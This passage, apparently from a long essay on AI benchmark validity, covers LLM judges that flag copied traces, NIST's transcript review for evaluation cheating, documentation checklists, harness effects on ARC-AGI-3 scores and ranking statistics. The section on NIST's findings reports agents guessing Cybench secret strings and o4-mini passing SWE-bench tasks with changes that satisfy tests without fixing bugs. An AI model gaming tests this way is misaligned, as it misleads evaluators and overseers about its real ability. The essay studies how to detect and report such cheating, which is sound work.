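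The judge's precision also depends on how common copying is, and copying made up about three-quarters of the 50 relevant traces. If the judge had the same error rates on a benchmark where only 5% of traces involved copying, about one flag in five would be right. Its error rates evidently vary, since it flagged none of 300 traces on one internal software benchmark, so evaluators can't assume a precision of 0.94 elsewhere. The judge's labels matched all the hand labels in another set, of 21 traces from a machine-learning benchmark, which is encouraging, but the set is too small to settle the question.

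Another reason to check by hand is that GPT-5.5, HackDetect's default judge, also produced 283 of the Frontier Science traces. If the default was used there, GPT-5.5 was judging its own work.

### What NIST learned from reading transcripts

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes a review by three language models. Each model reads every trace together with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known problems, then rates its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10. CAISI reported findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently led to a pass.

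Attempts to pass a task without solving it failed much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, a set of security challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string, all 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the string, but CAISI found that none of the guesses worked. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but clearly would not have fixed the bug. Counting attempts would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect on scores, although the count may be useful to someone studying how models behave.

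CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewers miss. In CAISI's experience, reviewer models struggled to tell from a trace whether the agent had passed, and they mistook legitimate solutions for cheating. They did better when they had the result and the intended solution. Disagreements between reviewers often revealed an unclear rule.

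One of the centre's early instructions was to flag every successful solution that differed from the expected one. This can catch shortcuts that nobody has listed, but not tasks whose expected solution never needed the advertised skill. To find such tasks, a reviewer could look in each passing trace for a step where an agent without the skill would have failed. If a trace has no such step, it gives the designer a good candidate for the next restricted baseline.

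## What benchmark documentation should state

A designer who discovers that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks can fix the tasks or publish the figure. People reading the leaderboard have to rely on the designer's documentation. Two 2025 reviews, one of agent benchmarks and one of language-model benchmarks in general, found that designers often leave out facts that would change how people interpret a score.

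### What designers leave out

Zhu and colleagues assessed agent benchmarks against their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they built from earlier audits, good practice in existing benchmarks and their own experience. They started with 78 benchmarks that had won academic awards or that eight AI companies had used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025. They narrowed these to 17 agent benchmarks and studied ten of the open-source ones in detail.

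A benchmark earns one point for each item it satisfies. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none satisfied all 13 reporting items. Adding up the results for each reporting item shows where the documentation was weakest.

| Reporting item | Benchmarks that satisfy it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Releases at least some of its data | 10 |
| States how the target capability relates to what it measures | 10 |
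| States whether it evaluates a model or a whole agent framework | 10 |
| Releases the evaluation harness | 9 |
| Describes steps to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 |
| Discusses the possible effect of unavoidable flaws | 6 |
| Reports a non-AI baseline, such as human experts | 6 |
| Measures the effect of unavoidable flaws | 3 |
| Takes measures against data contamination | 3 |
| Explains how to interpret results in light of the flaws | 2 |
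| Plans regular updates | 1 |
| Reports statistical significance | 1 |
| Reports the score of a trivial agent | 1 |

All ten benchmarks clearly stated the capability they were meant to measure, but some had tasks or checks that let agents pass without it. The item most likely to reveal this problem is a trivial agent's score, which is one of three items that only one benchmark satisfied. That benchmark was GAIA, a test of general assistants, which used a search engine as its trivial agent.

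The checklist's scoring gives little weight to reporting a trivial-agent score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues average the scores for task validity, outcome validity and reporting into an overall score out of 100 on their project website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Omitting a trivial-agent score therefore lowers a benchmark's overall score by 1/13 of one third, or 2.6 points. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has the highest reporting score (92.3) even though it lacks a trivial-agent score. SWE-bench Verified has the lowest reporting score (30.8).

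The points also depend on what the assessors found. Cybench and MLE-bench passed the item on interpreting results because Zhu and colleagues saw no significant flaws that needed explaining. If someone found a significant flaw later, the same documentation would fail the item.

As a model of good reporting, they rewrote the documentation of BIRD, in which an agent turns plain English questions into database queries. Their version gives an expert's score (92.96%), an idle agent's score (0%) and the share of reference queries that are wrong (11.65%). It then estimates an agent's true success rate as

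$$\mu = e + (1-2e)\,p_0$$

where $p_0$ is the measured success rate and $e$ the share of wrong reference queries. The formula assumes that a recorded pass and a recorded failure are equally likely to be mistaken. For the idle agent, it gives a true success rate of 11.65%, which is absurd for an agent that submits nothing. The correction may be reasonable for agents that score near the middle of the range, but a designer who publishes one should state its assumptions too.

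#### The wider review of language-model benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model and then human reviewers removed papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving the 445 in the review. Most papers had one main reviewer. Reviewers coded 46 papers twice, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

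Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their items from convenient sources. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, to show how this can narrow a test. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME questions wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

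"Measuring What Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks" makes eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity. Each recommendation comes with a short checklist. Designers would publish the checklists as an appendix and give a reason for every item they skipped.

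Applying the recommendations to GSM8K, Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They want more clarity when people extend the results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The questions support the first claim well but the second poorly, and readers can learn this only from the documentation.

### What existing formats ask for

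None of the checklist's 13 reporting items covers episode length, the stopping rule or changes that an agent never faces in the task. A designer could satisfy all of them for cart-pole without mentioning that the test lasts ten seconds. The closest item is the trivial agent's score, which may show that something is missing but not what. The checklist also requires designers to freeze the environment at release, but not to state what freezing it leaves untested.

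Bean and colleagues' checklist requires designers to acknowledge any aspect of the phenomenon that they have excluded, which would include "recovering after a push" or "noticing that a price has changed". But it doesn't mention episode length or stopping rules, so designers have to notice these exclusions themselves. Someone who never considered a ten-second episode a restriction is unlikely to list what it excludes.

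*BetterBench* (2024) is broader, with 46 criteria drawn from expert interviews and published work. It applies them to 24 benchmarks, eight of which were not designed for foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots), and adds a shorter checklist for minimum quality. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the existing guidance, including this framework, as focused mainly on tasks that don't need several steps of reasoning. A benchmark that takes a single answer to each question has little need to define when an attempt ends.

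*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard document that records a benchmark's objectives, methodology, data sources and limitations. Time limits and stopping rules could go under methodology, and untested dynamics under limitations, but the headings don't prompt anyone to include them. Studies with benchmark creators and users suggested that the cards make it easier to choose a benchmark, but that doesn't mean people will draw sounder conclusions from its scores.

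In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, an initial public draft of government guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft covers budgets, with an example of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. The draft also emphasises recording settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is.

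A token budget limits the length of an episode, so readers who know it can judge whether an agent had enough tokens to do the task. But they can't tell from the budget whether success counts at any point in the episode or only at the end, or whether the agent has to recognise that it has finished.

AI 800-2 and a July 2026 document from the international network NAAIMES are mainly for people who run evaluations. The NAAIMES document excludes the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results, and it leaves agent evaluations largely to other guidance, including AI 800-2. Task designers need their own documentation format because they set a task's time limit and decide what changes during an attempt.

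### A statement of what is measured

Nine entries would cover the gaps. Most need only a sentence or two, and designers already know much of what to write because they made the relevant choices when building the task.

1. The skill, with a definition precise enough to tell which agents lack it. "Balancing" is too loose for cart-pole. "Keeping the pole within 12° of vertical for ten seconds while the cart stays on the track" is something a reader can compare with their own needs. If people disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues suggest also defining what it excludes, such as the repetition of memorised answers in a test of reasoning.

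2. The episode length and any budget, with the reason for each. "Five minutes without reward, or 100 hours in total", the rule in the Atari protocol SABER, distinguishes a limit on stalling from a limit on play. The entry should also give the share of attempts that reached the limit and state whether the agent knew about it.

3. The stopping rule. This means stating who ends the attempt, whether the goal has to hold at any step, at the last step or for a set period, and what happens to an attempt that runs out of time.

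4. What varies and what stays fixed. Variation before the start and variation during the attempt need separate lines, because a random start may require only one look at the world.

5. What the success check inspects and what it ignores. In OSWorld, for example, Zhu and colleagues found that the check covers only the parts of the computer that matter to the task, so an agent could pass while causing damage elsewhere.

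6. The scores of restricted baselines, with confidence intervals and a description of what each agent lacked.

7. Known shortcuts, with the date someone found each one and an estimate of its effect on scores. If nobody has looked for shortcuts, the entry should state that instead of "none known".

8. The harness, the version of the benchmark and the settings. GAIA's documentation, for instance, didn't specify versions of tools such as Python, so two teams could report scores from different setups without realising it.

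9. Claims that the score doesn't support. The designer can list the conclusions that a hurried reader is most likely to draw from the benchmark's name, and state which of them the other eight entries rule out.

The last entry is the hardest to write because designers have an incentive to claim that their benchmark measures a broad skill. The sixth entry makes the last one harder to avoid, because a designer who has just reported that a blind agent wins can't easily describe the task as a test of perception.

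#### The statement filled in for SMAC

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a useful example because many researchers relied on it; Ellis and colleagues counted more than 600 citations. They describe its 14 battles as being of three kinds, those between equal armies, those in which the enemy has extra units, and those that require a particular trick. In one battle of the last kind, the agents have three long-range units and must defeat five enemies that fight at close range. The trick is "kiting", or making an enemy give chase while staying far enough away to avoid most of the damage.

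The table uses their analysis to fill in the statement. The entries for episode length and stopping rule are instructions to SMAC's maintainers, who would supply the values for each map.

| Entry | Statement for SMAC |
|---|---|
| Skill | Winning small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and the units can't send messages. This includes finding tactics such as kiting and concentrating fire on one enemy at a time. |
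| Episode length | Give each map's limit in steps, the reason for it and the share of battles that reach it. |
| Stopping rule | State what ends a battle and how a battle counts if time runs out. |
| Varies or fixed | Each map fixes the unit types and starting positions, and the game's built-in program always controls the enemy. The course of the battle varies little on most maps. |
| Success check | Whether the team wins. The check doesn't inspect whether any agent used what it saw. |
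| Restricted baseline | Agents that knew only the time step and their own identity matched fully informed agents on at least four maps, and played well on ten of the 14 with at least one of two algorithms. |
| Known shortcut | A team can repeat a memorised sequence of actions. |
| Harness and version | Give the versions of SMAC and StarCraft II, the algorithm and its settings, and what the algorithm could see during training. |
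| Unsupported claims | That agents can react to surprises, share information that only one of them has, or fight unfamiliar armies and opponents. |

Revised to reflect the table, SMAC's claim to test coordination would read: "SMAC's win rate measures how well a learning algorithm finds winning team tactics for 14 fixed battles against a built-in opponent. In most of these battles, a high win rate is not evidence that agents react to what they see or coordinate under uncertainty."

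The revised claim is less impressive, but it preserves what was difficult about SMAC, which is finding the tactics. It also affects how to report results, because an average over all 14 maps mixes ten on which blind agents did well with four on which they failed. Separate averages would show whether a new algorithm's advantage comes from the four maps where observation may matter.

The entry on variation for the later version, SMACv2, would list random unit types and starting positions, but almost nothing that changes during a battle.

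### Why the harness belongs in the claim

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is neutral between providers, while the adapter uses features OpenAI designed to manage context, the material a model has available as it works.

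The 37.2-point difference therefore doesn't reflect improvement in the model over time, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026). The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

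The 99.9% score is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's context features, provided its own work resembles the benchmark. To compare Astra with a rival model, an evaluator would need to run both on the Standard harness or give each model its own provider's features. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the Standard harness would credit Astra with gains that may have come from the adapter.

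Both figures depend on the harness as well as the model. Even a neutral harness limits what the model can see and how it can act, and those limits may suit one model better than another. A claim that a model saturates the benchmark should also name the harness, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to measure improvement, while 62.7% leaves plenty.

Whether the adapter's help matters depends on the advertised skill. If ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules, help with organising its history might only remove an obstacle. If deciding what to remember is part of the skill, the adapter handles part of what the benchmark is meant to test. The foundation could investigate this by giving comparable features to a much weaker model. A score near 100% would suggest that the features account for most of the result, while a low score would suggest that they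 mainly help an already capable model.

A leaderboard row has room to state the two results as "Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness" and "Astra scored 99.9% with context features designed by OpenAI". The shorter "Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" omits the test setup, so readers have to guess which comparison they are looking at.

### Cost, disclosure and unread documents

Most of the statement takes little effort to write, but running restricted baselines can take a lot of computation. On a benchmark of 200 tasks with the 500,000-token budget from NIST's example, a restricted agent that used its whole budget on every task would need 100 million weighted tokens. Running it on a random sample of 50 tasks would cut that to 25 million, but would widen the margin of error to about 14 percentage points either way if the agent passed half of them. That is too rough for ranking systems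 but enough to reveal a serious problem. There is little reason to leave out an idle agent, since running one uses almost no tokens.

Checking can also save money by catching faults before other people build on them. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, the cybersecurity benchmark, they found that agents consistently passed one type of attack in trial runs. The cause was a shortcut through the test network, and success rates fell by 10% after the developers closed it. Bean and colleagues accept that designers will skip some items for practical reasons. An entry such as "not measured, because training a blind agent was too expensive" is still useful, because readers then know not to assume that the result would have been reassuring.

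*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) introduces a way to automatically generate benchmark documentation, which would reduce the effort further. It should work best for facts that already appear in a paper or the code, such as a time limit, but it can't provide the score of a baseline that nobody ran.

A list of known shortcuts can also show people how to exploit them, which is a good reason to repair a shortcut before describing it in detail. But leaving shortcuts out of the documentation gives limited protection, because a learning algorithm can find them without reading about them. For example, an algorithm that trains on SMAC's maps can exploit the fixed starting positions whether or not the documentation mentions them. The omission mostly keeps the information from people who interpret the scores.

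Designers can often publish the rules of a test without publishing its contents. Scale AI, for example, has described the subjects and review process of DualChem, its benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that the key was to use questions no model had seen and to hold the data out.

When a benchmark's questions are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and outside audits found many of the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist addresses this by asking for both openness and protection, for example a public set of tasks alongside a private one. If designers produce both sets in the same way, faults in the public tasks suggest that the private ones may have similar faults. An independent auditor could then inspect the private set directly.

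*Auto-BenchmarkCard* cites research on model cards, the documents developers publish with their models. That research found that developers usually describe the model and its training but often leave the fields for evaluation, limitations and risks blank. Only 14% of cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those were identical. If benchmark designers treated the nine entries the same way, the entry for unsupported claims would soon contain one standard sentence about scores not reflecting real-world performance, and readers would learn nothing from it about a particular benchmark.

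Numbers are harder to fill in by habit, and they can go where people will see them. A leaderboard could report a score on τ-bench's airline tasks as "56% (idle agent: 38%)", which takes up hardly more space than "56%" and would reach readers who never open the paper. For SMAC, the blind agents' win rate could go in the next column. A leaderboard can't display all nine entries, but it can show the baseline and the harness, the two most likely to change how someone reads the score.

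### What a ranking can support

Some benchmark users may feel that much of this documentation is unnecessary. If they want to know which of two systems is better, a narrow test is enough as long as it ranks them correctly. A school could choose its runners for a 200-metre event by holding a 100-metre race.

The history of AI gives this view some support. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Pavlus's two historical examples suggest one possible explanation, since both compare methods. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and interest in AI declined. In 2012, a neural network beat other algorithms on ImageNet,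 an image classification benchmark, and researchers turned to deep learning. They could conclude that the new method deserved attention without believing that ImageNet measured everything people mean by "seeing".

Whether a narrow test preserves the ranking of systems depends on how the missing difficulty affects each one. Suppose every agent passes the 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that an idle agent passes. A 10-point lead on the other 31 tasks then shrinks to 6.2 points overall, but the ranking stays the same.

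Suppose agent A passes all 19 of those tasks and nine of the other 31, or 28 in total (56%). Agent B passes 11 of the 19 and 16 of the 31, or 27 in total (54%). Agent A ranks first, although B succeeds on 52% of the tasks that require some action and A on only 29%. If the benchmark is meant to find the agent that is better at making bookings, it ranks the two in the wrong order.

A narrow test is more trustworthy for comparing systems of the same kind than for comparing systems that may succeed for different reasons. Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, for example, learn in similar ways. In the Atari experiments on time limits, Rainbow-IQN beat Rainbow whether games were limited to 5 minutes, 30 minutes or not at all, so the shortest test ranked them correctly, though it understated the gap. The Brute, which only stores sequences of moves, beat DQN at Space Invaders when the game was fully predictable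 but did far worse when it was slightly unpredictable.

Chance can also determine which system ranks higher. If one system passes 80% of 500 tasks and another passes 77%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 8 points, treating the two sets of results as independent, so either system could be better. Publishing results for individual tasks would let readers compare the systems task by task, which is more precise.

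NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions. ExecutiveGov notes that the two may differ and need different calculations. NIST demonstrated its method for estimating the wider figure on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method helps readers judge whether a ranking would hold on a new set of questions, but it can't make up for a difficulty that is missing from the whole population.

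A ranking is evidence that one system scores higher than another on the benchmark's tasks, under its harness and limits, if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It can also help users choose between systems when their own tasks resemble the benchmark in the ways the documentation lists. It doesn't establish that the winner has the advertised skill, since the best of ten agents on a SMAC map may be the best at memorising. It also doesn't show how much better the winner is, because score floors and time limits can compress the gap.

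Designers who want to make stronger claims about their rankings could test them by running six systems on both the ordinary benchmark and a harder version that contains the missing difficulty. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match exactly only once in 720 times, so a match would be good evidence that the ordinary benchmark ranks systems of that kind correctly. With only three systems, the orders would match by chance one time in six, so a match would be much weaker evidence. A new system that works differently from all the others, as the Brute did, would need its own run on the harder version before anyone trusted its place in the ranking.
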